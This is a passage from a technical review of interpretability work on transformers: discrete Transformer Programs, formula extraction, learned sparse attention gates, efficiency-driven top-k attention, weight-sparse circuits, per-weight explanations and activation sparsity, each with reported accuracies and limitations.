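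| Task | Accuracy | Lines before | Lines after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the input | 99.8% | 1,893 | 713 |
| Count each token (histogram) | 100% | 324 | 160 |
| Double histogram | 98.4% | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sort | 99.8% | 1,503 | 635 |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 1,880 | 666 |
| Check brackets, one type | 99.3% | 9,975 | 892 |
| Check brackets, two types | 99.1% | 5,406 | 733 |

Standard transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most of these tasks, except for the two histogram tasks, where the built-in counting heads may have helped the Transformer Programs. Both got worse when Friedman and colleagues doubled the maximum length to 16, and worse again when they also doubled the vocabulary. The Transformer Programs declined much faster and trailed by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

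The programs compared better with standard transformers on real text. In one task, which was to mark the names of people, places and organizations in news sentences of up to 32 words, the program had an F1 score of 76.1. F1 penalizes both missed names and false ones. A small standard transformer scored 70.5, and giving each word its most common label scored 66.2. On four text classification tasks, the programs were within three points of standard transformers in either direction. However, a method that ignores word order came within about a point of the program on three of the four, so those three hardly test attention. Word order mattered more on the fourth, sorting questions by topic, where the standard transformer scored 88.6% and the program 85.6%.

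Accuracy per token can also hide how often a model fails. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke trained 2,160 of these models for *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) and counted how many complete answers were right. Their best model for ranking tokens by frequency got 83% of tokens right but only 16% of complete answers. The figures were 75% and 3% for adding numbers of up to two digits, a task from a later study.

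### The gap between the soft model and the program

Much of the loss arises when the blended choices become discrete. Lee and colleagues trained a soft model on addition that, at one point during training, got 90.5% of sums right, while the program they extracted from the same weights got 14.2%. Apparently the later layers had come to rely on blends that no single option could replace. Annealing to the end of the run reduced the loss, but the final model got only 56% right.

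The outcome also depends on the random seed. Lee and colleagues trained five models on double histogram, changing only the seed. Every model scored above 99.8% while the choices were still soft. The finished programs scored 32%, 77%, 92%, 97% and 100%, so reporting only the best run would make the task look solved.

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to improve the transition by moving from softmax to sparsemax as the temperature falls. With $\tilde s = (s+g)/\tau$ for the noisy scores, the weights are

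$$y = (1-a)\,\mathrm{softmax}(\tilde s) + a\,\mathrm{sparsemax}(\tilde s), \qquad a = \frac{\tau_1 - \tau}{\tau_1 - \tau_2}$$

The mixing factor *a* rises from 0 to 1 as the temperature drops from $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$. Sparsemax puts all the weight on one option once its score, divided by the temperature, leads by at least 1. With noisy scores of 2.4 and 1.7, that happens at any temperature below 0.7, so most choices are discrete well before training ends. However, these discrete choices have a gradient of exactly zero.

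Lai-Dang and colleagues also added heads that mix matching rules with graded scores, and gave the counting heads information about position. Together, the three changes raised accuracy on frequency ranking from 76.4% to 80.8% and on double histogram from 66.8% to 91.8%. Accuracy on the other tasks was already 98% or more. The programs for all eight tasks became shorter, with the frequency ranking program shrinking by a third, though Lai-Dang and colleagues count lines differently from Friedman and colleagues. The new models still got only 59% of tokens right when reversing a string with a vocabulary size and length of 16.

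Sparsemax may not account for much of this improvement. On frequency ranking, the new transition alone lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 73.6%, although it shortened the program from 1,334 lines to 920. Added to the other two changes, it raised accuracy by about two points. The large gain on double histogram also depends on a weak baseline. Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.4% for the old method, and Lee and colleagues' best model trained with that method matched this figure. When Lee and colleagues implemented the three changes themselves, average accuracy on frequency ranking fell from 82% to 65%. Their implementation may differ in important ways, but the improvement is evidently not easy to reproduce.

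### Reading formulas off a network

Transformer Programs store categories and counts, so they suit sorting tasks better than physics tasks. *Weights to Code*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes the Discrete Transformer, whose residual stream is instead a list of ordinary numbers. Its attention heads only copy these numbers. Small MLPs do the arithmetic, and most of them read two numbers and output one. Training uses Lai-Dang and colleagues' mixture of softmax and sparsemax.

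Because heads and MLPs have different functions, researchers can examine them with different tools. They use sample inputs to test whether each head always reads the token a fixed distance back, or reads the largest or smallest of the last few values. For each MLP, they record inputs and outputs and run symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits them. They then start at the model's output and substitute these head rules and formulas backwards until only the model's input remains.

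One model had to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. Both of its heads copy the previous bit, and its MLP multiplies that bit by the current one after shifting both. With *x* for the current bit and *p* for the previous one, the extracted program amounts to

$$v = 3.57\,(p - 0.41)(x - 0.41) - 0.61$$
$$y = -0.56\,v + 0.17\,x + 0.17\,p$$

For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, this gives 0.01, 1.00, 1.00 and −0.01. Multiplying out the brackets gives almost exactly $x + p - 2xp$, the standard formula for this function.

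In *Weights to Code*, the programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. On the other four, they scored 99% for adding binary numbers, 98% for checking brackets, 67% for dividing binary numbers by 3, and 2% for simulating motion in a magnetic field. MIPS, an earlier method that extracts programs from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, was perfect on 21 of the 24. The Discrete Transformer also recovered accurate formulas for two tasks with continuous values, a moving average and the height of a falling object, which MIPS cannot handle.

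These scores have two limitations. The benchmark leaves out tasks whose rules the formula search cannot express, such as recognizing palindromes. There is also no ordinary transformer for comparison, so the scores don't show how much discreteness reduces performance.

One of the perfect scores is for PARITY, which hard attention can solve here because the model writes out the running parity, as in a chain of thought. In the related program for running sums, a head fetches the next input from exactly nine positions back. This offset is correct only because every input in the experiment has ten numbers, and the program would add the wrong numbers if an input had eleven.

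### Can a person read the programs?

The code makes some errors easy to explain. One of Lee and colleagues' histogram programs scored 100% on its test set. Given seven 4s in a row, however, it counts them correctly but outputs six. Its list of possible outputs stops at six because no training example had seven as its answer. Lee and colleagues fixed this by retraining the model on data with larger counts.

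Longer programs are much harder to follow. Lee and colleagues' program for frequency ranking has 2,145 lines and 96 heads and MLPs. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should output 4, 3, 1, but it outputs 4, 4, 1. They traced the error in the second position to a head that correctly counts four 4s. Without that count, the classifier scores the right answer, 3, at 15.89 and the wrong answer, 4, at 15.80. The count lowers the score for 3 by 8.58 and the score for 4 by only 1.45, so the program outputs 4. This explains the error exactly, but it doesn't explain why the classifier has those weights or how the program ranks tokens in general. Lee and colleagues say they did not recover the full algorithm.

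Friedman and colleagues suggest that for complex tasks, a program is better understood as a collection of individually interpretable features than as a single algorithm, and they concede that the programs can be complicated and unintuitive. Their 300-line sorting program includes a head that attends to a 1 when filling an early position and to a 4 when filling a late one, which makes the correct output more likely but does not sort the list. In the program that labels names, a word is more likely to be labeled a place if the word before it belongs to a learned category that includes "at" and "In", but also "Saturday" and "match".

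Short programs can be obscure too. The Discrete Transformer learned to add numbers and take the remainder after division by 3. If *s* is the sum of the last result and the next number, its program simplifies to roughly

$$y = 0.90 - \frac{0.66}{s + 0.59} - \frac{0.56}{s - 2.53} + 0.16\,s$$

For sums from 0 to 4, this expression comes within 0.03 of the correct remainders, which are 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1. Anyone can evaluate this single line, but few people would recognize it as a remainder. It also fails outside the range the model needed. For a sum of 5, it gives about 1.4, but the remainder is 2.

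### What blocks larger models

The largest models in these studies are tiny. Lee and colleagues trained Transformer Programs with six layers of 16 heads and 8 MLPs, or 144 components, on strings of 15 brackets. The longest inputs were 64-word sentences for text classification. Vasylenko and colleagues' language models with entmax attention were larger, at 420 million parameters, but only their attention was sparse. They used ordinary residual streams and MLPs, so nobody can write the models out as short programs.

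For many tasks, the obstacle is optimization. Friedman and colleagues showed this for reversing strings of up to 16 tokens, which takes only two heads with an MLP between them, much as in the RASP program. Trained from a random start, a two-layer model got about 24% of tokens right. When they set the heads' choices by hand and trained only the MLP, accuracy was about 95%. When they set everything except the variables that the second head reads, accuracy was at most 20%. The architecture can express the solution and the MLP is easy to train, but gradient descent rarely finds the right attention choices.

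More capacity or data did not reliably help. Going from four layers to six did not improve Lee and colleagues' best result for one type of bracket. For frequency ranking, increasing the number of training examples from 20,000 to 50,000 lowered average accuracy from 82% to 69%. Changing the mix of training examples worked better. Using more training examples overall and including more two-digit numbers raised the share of correct sums from 3% to 58%, and further changes raised it to 76%. The final program still makes errors, such as computing 19 + 22 as 31.

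The architecture adds limits beyond the theoretical limits of hard attention. A matching rule links each query value to a single key value, so a head cannot attend to every token smaller than the current one, which is the natural way to sort. Friedman and colleagues tried more flexible rules and got similar accuracy but less readable programs. Lookup tables also grow quickly. An MLP that reads two variables needs 64 entries if each variable has 8 possible values, but 100 million if each can be any of 10,000 words. The text models avoid this by representing each word with a few learned categories, such as one that groups "at" with "Saturday".

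Lee and colleagues wrote programs by hand to see what exact solutions require. Their addition program needs two more layers than the numbers have digits, because each layer moves the carry one column. Their program for frequency ranking uses a table that grows roughly as $N^V$ for inputs of length *N* and a vocabulary of size *V*. The table has about 260,000 entries for 8 tokens and 6 symbols, and more than $10^{19}$ when *N* and *V* are both 16. They do not claim that these solutions are the smallest possible.

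In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) avoid the gradient problem by searching directly for a C-RASP program that accepts one set of example strings and rejects another. They use simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a candidate program and occasionally accepts a change for the worse to avoid getting stuck. Finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds for each of their benchmarks, while training an ordinary transformer on some of the same languages took up to several hours. The search never uses a relaxed version of the program, so there is no gap between relaxed and discrete versions to close at the end. However, the benchmarks are formal languages with short known programs, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with program length.

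## Making a trained language model's attention sparse

Transformers with discrete attention are hard to train from scratch, so Draye and colleagues start with an ordinary trained language model. They fine-tune it to use as few attention links as possible while predicting text almost as well as before. A link is a pair of tokens in one attention head, where one token reads from the other. They applied the method to models with up to 7 billion parameters, far larger than any Transformer Program.

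### Closing links without losing accuracy

Every pair of tokens in every head gets an on/off gate that opens with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$. The gates use the model's existing queries and keys, so they need no new parameters. Gumbel-softmax provides a gradient for the random choices. Adding the gates disrupts the model at first, but it recovers within a few training steps.

Training then penalizes the expected number of open gates in each layer:

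$$\mathbb{E}[|A|] = \sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

For example, three gates that open with probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05 count as 1.15 links. A penalty on softmax weights would work less well because it could make weights small but not zero, and small weights still let information through.

The right strength for the penalty is hard to guess. If it is too weak, most links stay open, and if it is too strong, the model closes all of them. Draye and colleagues instead set a limit τ on the model's loss and look for the fewest links that respect it:

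$$\max_{\lambda>0}\ \min_{\theta}\ \Big[\sum_{l} \mathbb{E}[|A_l|] + \lambda\,(\mathrm{CE} - \tau)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *l* for the layer, and CE for the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the actual next token. The multiplier λ sets how much the loss counts compared with the links. It rises when the loss is above τ, so training focuses on prediction, and falls when the loss is below τ, so training closes more links. In one run the loss jumped after about 100,000 steps, and the pressure to close links eased automatically until the model recovered.

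The result is sparse attention, not hard attention, because each open link keeps its softmax weight, which still depends on the tokens behind closed gates. Suppose a head with 64-dimensional keys can attend to 64 tokens, and $q \cdot k$ is 16 for one token and −8 for the other 63, so that the first gate is open and the others are almost certainly closed. Softmax divides these numbers by 8 before it computes the weights, and the open link gets a weight of 0.24. If $q \cdot k$ is −16 for the other tokens instead, the same gates are open and closed, but the open link's weight is 0.46. A list of open links therefore shows exactly which values a head can use, but not how much weight each one gets.

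### Learning which objects affect each other

The gates come from *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), which used them in a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change. *SPARTAN* also used the self-adjusting constraint, adapted from a 2018 method by Rezende and Viola. Its tokens are objects, such as the ball and paddles in the video game Pong, and an open gate means that one object affects another in the next moment. For example, the gate between two billiard balls needs to be open only when they are about to collide.

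Lei and colleagues argue that softmax weights are an unreliable guide to such links. A model can predict an object's movement as long as the true cause gets some weight, even if irrelevant objects get more. If each link adds a penalty, the accurate model with the lowest penalty keeps only the true cause.

Lei and colleagues could test this because a simulation's true links are known. They counted the links one would have to add or remove to turn the model's graph into the true one. On Pong, the average was 1.5 for SPARTAN and 6.4 for an ordinary transformer. On a physics simulation with balls, ladders and cannons, the averages were 1.2 and 6.3. The ordinary transformer did worse even though they chose the cutoff for its attention weights that suited it best. SPARTAN's predictions were also slightly more accurate in both simulations. On recordings of real traffic, removing irrelevant objects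 changed the ordinary transformer's error by about 33% and SPARTAN's by less than 22%.

This is better evidence that the gates find the right links than any language experiment provides, because text has no true graph to compare them with. However, each SPARTAN token represents a single object, so it is clear what a link connects, whereas the vector at one position in a language model may hold information from many earlier tokens.

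SPARTAN also has a stricter penalty. If B reads from A in the first layer and C reads from B in the second, A can affect C without a direct link. Lei and colleagues therefore count all routes through the network by multiplying the layers' gate matrices:

$$\bar{A} = (A^{L} + I)\cdots(A^{2} + I)(A^{1} + I)$$

The identity matrix *I* accounts for each token also keeping its own information in the residual stream. $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the number of routes from token *j* to token *i*, and SPARTAN penalizes these routes. Draye and colleagues penalize only the links within each layer, so a few links per layer can still combine into many routes across layers.

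### Looking up a carry only when needed

Draye and colleagues' clearest example is a four-layer model, with one head per layer, that adds two-digit numbers. They trained it with a fixed penalty instead of the self-adjusting one.

For 42 + 35, the position for the ones digit of the answer reads the 2 and the 5 in the first layer, and the position for the tens digit reads the 4 and the 3. No digit needs a carry, so the second layer fetches nothing. For 47 + 38, the first layer follows the same pattern, but 7 + 8 is 15, so the tens position opens a link in the second layer to fetch the carry, and the tens digit becomes 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. For 67 + 58, both the ones and the tens produce a carry, so the second layer fetches two carries.

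A gate can respond to a carry because it depends on the key as well as the query. A position whose digits add up to 10 or more can produce a key that opens the gate, and other positions can produce keys that leave it closed. A person can then see from the attention map alone whether the model carried. The map does not show how the model turns 7 and 8 into a 5 and a carry, because that calculation happens in the MLPs and the penalty covers only attention.

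### How many links remain

For the language models, Draye and colleagues set the loss limit slightly above the original model's loss. Both models' final losses were within 0.01 of the limit.

| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Loss limit | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Share of links still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
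| Open links per token in each head | about 0.07 | about 1.1 |
| Training time on one H100 GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

If the percentages count only the tokens that a head can attend to, they determine the number of links per token. A typical head in GPT-2 would then read something at only one position in 14.

Although the two percentages are similar, OLMo-7B has far more open links to read than GPT-2. GPT-2 has 144 heads and about 10 open links per token across the whole model. OLMo-7B has 1,024 heads and about 1,150 open links per token, down from more than 260,000 but still too many for anyone to follow one by one.

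Making attention sparse reduces accuracy only slightly on average. A rise in loss of 0.02 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 2% less probability, and a rise of 0.04 means about 4% less. Draye and colleagues also report that the sparse OLMo stays close to the original on a range of standard benchmarks. However, an average can hide large losses on a few tokens. OLMo's loss would also rise by 0.04 if 99% of its predictions stayed the same and the correct token became 55 times less probable in the remaining 1%. The model could therefore get much worse at a rare but important skill while its average loss rose only slightly.

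### Smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues tested whether fewer links make a model easier to understand by looking for circuits in the original and sparse versions. They gave each model a prompt and a corrupted version that leads to a different answer. They replaced each component's activity with its activity on the corrupted prompt, and ranked the components by how much this weakened the model's preference for the correct answer. The circuit is the smallest set of top-ranked components that preserves 90% of that preference when the rest are switched off.

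In one task, GPT-2 reads a string of letters, then most of the string again, and must predict the next letter. The original model needs 61 of its 144 heads, and the sparse model needs 9. Most of the 9 show the clean pattern of induction heads, each reading from a fixed distance back. The other tasks include working out who receives an object in a sentence about two people, choosing an end year later than a start year, and completing the documentation of a Python function. Across tasks and models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

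The reduction in heads is smaller than the reduction in links, but more informative. Training had already closed more than 99% of the links, so a circuit made of links was bound to shrink. But the penalty doesn't directly require a task to use fewer heads, since the model could have spread its remaining links across many heads.

Sparse attention also helps with attribution graphs, which trace how one concept in the model activates another. Draye and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" and examined how the concept "large" leads to the answer "small". Explaining 80% of that influence takes more than 40 heads in the original model but only five in the sparse one. All five read from the word "large" and write to the last position. They attend to "large" because its position also contains information about "opposite". Closed links have no effect in such a graph, so computing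 one took several minutes instead of several hours. The graphs rely on an auxiliary network that only approximates the MLPs, so they leave out part of the computation.

The fine-tuning also removed most of the attention sink on the first token. The sink stays strong through the later layers of the original GPT-2, but in the sparse version, attention to the first token drops sharply after the third layer and is close to zero from the sixth onward. This makes sense because a head with nothing to fetch can now close all of its gates.

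These circuits describe the sparse model, not the original. On two tasks, only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. Individual links overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this, because they want training to reorganize the computation into something simpler. But anyone who wants to rely on the explanation has to deploy the sparse model. The researchers also warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations, and the general doubts about pruned circuits also apply.

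### Gaps in the evidence

Sparse attention has had only a preliminary test on long inputs. Draye and colleagues trained an ordinary and a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, with a context of 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its links, or about 16 per token in each head at this length. It found a fact hidden in a long text 91.9% of the time and a hidden passkey 92.2% of the time, compared with 91.8% and 92.5% for the ordinary version. These tasks suit sparse attention because the answer is in one place. If the percentage of links stays constant, longer texts will also have more links per token, which makes the model harder to read. Draye and colleagues leave contexts of 64,000 tokens or more as an open challenge.

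They did not test models that reason at length before answering, and left reinforcement learning, the usual way to train such models, to future work. A long chain of thought could need many more links than a short factual completion, or links to many different steps.

Draye and colleagues count heads and links and present a few cases that look clear, but they do not test with human readers whether the sparse model's behavior is any easier to predict. A circuit with 9 heads is surely easier to study than one with 61, but someone still has to work out what each head copies and what the MLPs do with it. It is also unknown whether a model trained with sparse attention from the start would have simpler circuits than one made sparse later.

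### Sparse attention built for speed

Several large language models already use sparse attention, but for a different reason. With ordinary attention, each new token requires a comparison with every earlier one, which is expensive when the input is a million tokens long. The Chinese company DeepSeek reduced this cost in a model that *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes. A small component called the lightning indexer gives every earlier token *s* a score for the current token *t*:

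$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\ \mathrm{ReLU}(q^I_{t,j} \cdot k^I_s)$$

The scoring step resembles attention, but it takes little compute because it has few heads and uses low-precision arithmetic. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and applies ordinary softmax attention to them. According to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), the GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 models use the same mechanism.

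Draye and colleagues argue that forcing top-*k* attention on a trained model breaks it. DeepSeek avoided this with a gradual transition. *IndexCache* (2026) explains that the indexer first learned to imitate the layer's combined attention while the rest of the model stayed fixed. DeepSeek then switched on the selection and trained everything together. DeepSeek also chose a large *k* of 2,048. That is about 1.6% of a 128,000-token text, but in a text shorter than 2,048 tokens the indexer excludes nothing. The prompts that researchers use to find circuits are usually much shorter than that, so their circuits would be as dense as before.

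Even on long texts, the selection is of limited use to a reader. The indexer learns from the combined attention of all the heads, so some head probably attends to each selected token, but the selection doesn't show which head or why. The indexer is also a second scoring system that needs its own explanation.

DeepSeek's later models save more computation but make the selected items harder to interpret. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models in which some layers merge every four tokens into one entry before selecting. Neighboring entries overlap, so each is a learned blend of eight tokens. The smaller model selects 512 entries and the larger one 1,024, and both also read the last 128 tokens directly. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and attend to all the entries. A link in such a model points to a blend of several tokens, so even where the model attends is less exact.

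*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model in which some layers select 512 entries and others reuse the most recent selection. DeepSeek did this to reduce memory use and computation, but it might also help a reader a little, since there are fewer selections to examine. DeepSeek also trained this model with sparse attention from the beginning, at a length of 64,000 tokens, which shows that large models can learn with top-*k* selection without first learning ordinary attention.

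Top-*k* selection gives every query the same number of tokens. It also blocks the training signal, as Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) point out in *DashAttention*. Their method divides the text into blocks of 64 tokens and selects blocks with entmax, which lets the number of blocks vary with the query and gives the selection a useful gradient. With this method, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 83.6% on a set of retrieval tests with 16,000 tokens while skipping about 75% of the blocks. Full attention scored 85.3%, and two methods with a fixed *k* scored 78.9% and 55.0%. On a broader set of long-context tests, skipping about 90% of the blocks lowered the score from 47.7% to 39.4%.

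Huang and colleagues also trained models with this selection and then ran them with full attention, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model's retrieval score to 86.7%. The model evidently does not need the skipped tokens to be absent. This is harmless if the goal is speed, but it means that the selection does not necessarily reveal the kind of simpler computation that Draye and colleagues hope their links reveal.

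There is little evidence that any of these designs makes a model more legible. Their developers mainly measure accuracy, speed and memory. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (August 2026) calls using interpretability to guide efficient attention "almost entirely unexplored". *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) does examine what an indexer selects when a model has to find one relevant line among many distractors. In the layer it examines, the indexer picked 58% of the tokens in the relevant line, compared with an average of 22% across all lines. The selection is sensible but still includes a great deal of irrelevant text.

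A more readable approach is to have the model state in words which part of the text it will read. Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, divide a long text into numbered chunks of about 2,000 tokens and prompt ordinary models to name the chunks they need. For example, a model asked how many years after its founding a company went public might first search the whole text, then read only chunk 2 for the founding year and chunk 7 for the stock listing, and finally subtract the years without reading any chunks. The software enforces each declaration by hiding the other chunks from the layers that normally read the whole text.

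Across 15 long-context tasks, this method cut the number of tokens that Gemma-4-31B attended to by 46% and lowered its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. For Qwen-3.6-27B, the reductions were 20% and 2.1 points. Ho and colleagues chose tasks that suit the method, and on six other sets of questions it either lowered accuracy or increased the number of tokens read.

Such a declaration is legible, and the software guarantees part of what it states. "Reading only chunk 7" correctly describes where the model looks in the text, but the model may still use information from other chunks. It processes the entire text once before it starts to answer, so the vectors stored for chunk 7 may contain information from chunks 1 to 6. It can also still see everything it has written so far, including what it wrote while it had access to the whole text.

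## Sparse weights, neurons and expert routing

Discrete attention makes it clearer which tokens a head attends to, but leaves the rest of the network dense. Researchers have also tried making other parts of transformers sparse.

| What is sparse | What is zero | When the zeros are chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Most links between tokens | Anew for each token |
| Weights | Most connections between components | Once, during training |
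| Neurons | The output of most neurons | Anew for each token |
| Experts | The output of most sub-networks in a layer | Anew for each token |

A network with few nonzero weights can still have most of its neurons active. Sparse activation doesn't guarantee sparse weights either, since each of the few active neurons may be connected to everything else.

### Setting almost all weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. Training starts with a dense network, which usually reaches its final sparsity halfway through the run.

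The limit on weights discourages spreading a concept across many neurons. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, so a concept that occupies many entries uses up scarce connections. Activations are also somewhat sparse, because the models keep only the largest quarter of the values at each point in the network.

To test whether this makes the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string so it can choose between `.add` and `+=`.

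For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performs it. These circuits are much finer than ones made of whole heads. A node is one neuron, one entry of a query, key or value, or one place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. They gave every node an on/off switch and trained the switches with a version of the straight-through method, penalizing both wrong answers and the number of nodes left on. They fixed each switched-off node at its average value from the training data. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

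The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with equal loss on ordinary code. Switching off only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task. Gao and colleagues concede that these checks do not show that a circuit is fully faithful, and the same doubt applies to pruned circuits in general.

### A string closer and a bracket counter

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quotation mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has started. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The head's query is nearly constant, so it attends to the opening mark, copies the type and predicts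 the matching closing mark.

This is almost a hard-attention lookup, and the value is as readable as the key. The circuit's two neurons, key and value have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 edges in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find such a circuit by inspecting the weights, without knowing the task in advance.

The circuit for remembering a variable's type also uses lookups. After the line `current = set()`, one head copies the name `current` to the position of `set()`. When the name appears again, a second head searches for the position that carries it and copies the type from there. An induction head finds its target in much the same way.

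The bracket-counting circuit determines whether the model ends a list with `]` or, if the list is nested, with `]]`. One value entry is active at every opening bracket. The head that reads this entry has a query close to zero and the same key everywhere, so it averages the entry over all the tokens so far. This average estimates how deeply the list is nested. If it exceeds a threshold, a later head shifts its attention away from the attention sink and the model predicts `]]`.

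The model can make mistakes because the average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of opening brackets. Suppose the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model predicts `]]` when the average is above 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list of the same length with one averages 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens also averages 0.1, so the model closes it with a single bracket. A stray opening bracket in a comment can cause the opposite error. If it comes before a flat list and there are 12 tokens in total, the average is 0.17 and the model predicts `]]`.

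Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit and then produced them in the full, unpruned model. Longer lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability, so the weakness does not come from sparse training. The circuit revealed errors on inputs that nobody had tested, which is some of the best evidence that a legible circuit can be useful.

The head in this circuit is also about as far from hard attention as a head can be. Even average-hard attention could not replace it, because its scores are nearly but not exactly equal. The head is still easy to understand because its query, key and value are each simple. It makes errors because it computes a proportion where the task needs a count, like the one in the C-RASP program for brackets.

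Gao and colleagues chose these three tasks because their circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified description leaves out components with another 1,217. Even in these models, some concepts are spread across several nodes that also do other things. Some nodes carry information in how strongly they activate, so an explanation has to cover that as well as when they activate.

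### What sparse weights cost

For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Gao and colleagues describe this as improving the tradeoff between capability and interpretability. However, they had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

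Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both in training and in use. Part of the reason is that AI chips multiply large, regular blocks of numbers very quickly, but the nonzero entries in a sparse matrix are scattered irregularly. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in its units for dense matrices and about 60 trillion in its other units. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips could not close it, because such chips would need extra space to route each weight separately. They consider sparse models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

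They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translators called bridges between the two at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's entry for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit to the entry for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues propose training bridged models on narrow but important behavior, such as deception, because explaining everything a frontier model does would take too many resources.

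Removing weights from a finished model takes much less computation, but it may not bring the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of an image classifier's weights and retrained the rest. The remaining weights fell into more clearly separated groups, but the circuits for recognizing particular classes, such as alligators, became slightly larger. A circuit in the original model contained about 11,000 nodes, or 15.0% of the total, and this share was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points higher in the pruned models.

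The same circuits looked 3 times smaller at 70% sparsity and 9 times smaller at 90% when measured by number of weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. Gao and colleagues count edges, so part of their 16-fold reduction may have the same cause. This cannot explain the whole reduction, since a circuit with 12 nodes is small by any measure. Unlike Gao's models, Zhang's process images and learned their task as dense networks, and both differences could matter. Zhang's result is therefore a warning about pruning finished models, but weaker evidence about training sparse ones.

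### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do other things in other tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines whether a short description can specify when a weight matters across all the text a model handles.

They set a single MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the token is a number between 200 and 299". To score a rule *f*, they restored the weight only where the rule applies and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

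$$\mathrm{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where the rule *f* holds. They then restored the weight everywhere except where *f* holds. A rule is good if the first test undoes at least 75% of the increase in loss from removing the weight, the second undoes at most 25%, and the rule holds at no more than half of all positions.

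For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the increase. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.009, the opposite rule recovers 10%, and the rule passes.

Many rules that fit the original text failed on new text. The strictest test required a rule to do reliably well on average across ten new samples.

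| Model | Weights with a good rule on the original text | On ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between the story models is the fairest because they have the same architecture, and there the sparse model did about six times better. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the test, but roughly 85–90% of the nonzero weights have no reliable short description by this test. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

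### Allowing only a few neurons at a time

Activation sparsity leaves the weights dense but silences most neurons for any given token. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer models on simple children's stories with the MLP

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x))$$

TopK keeps the *K* most active neurons and sets the rest to zero, much as top-*k* attention does with tokens. The main model keeps only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer, which forces each neuron to specialize.

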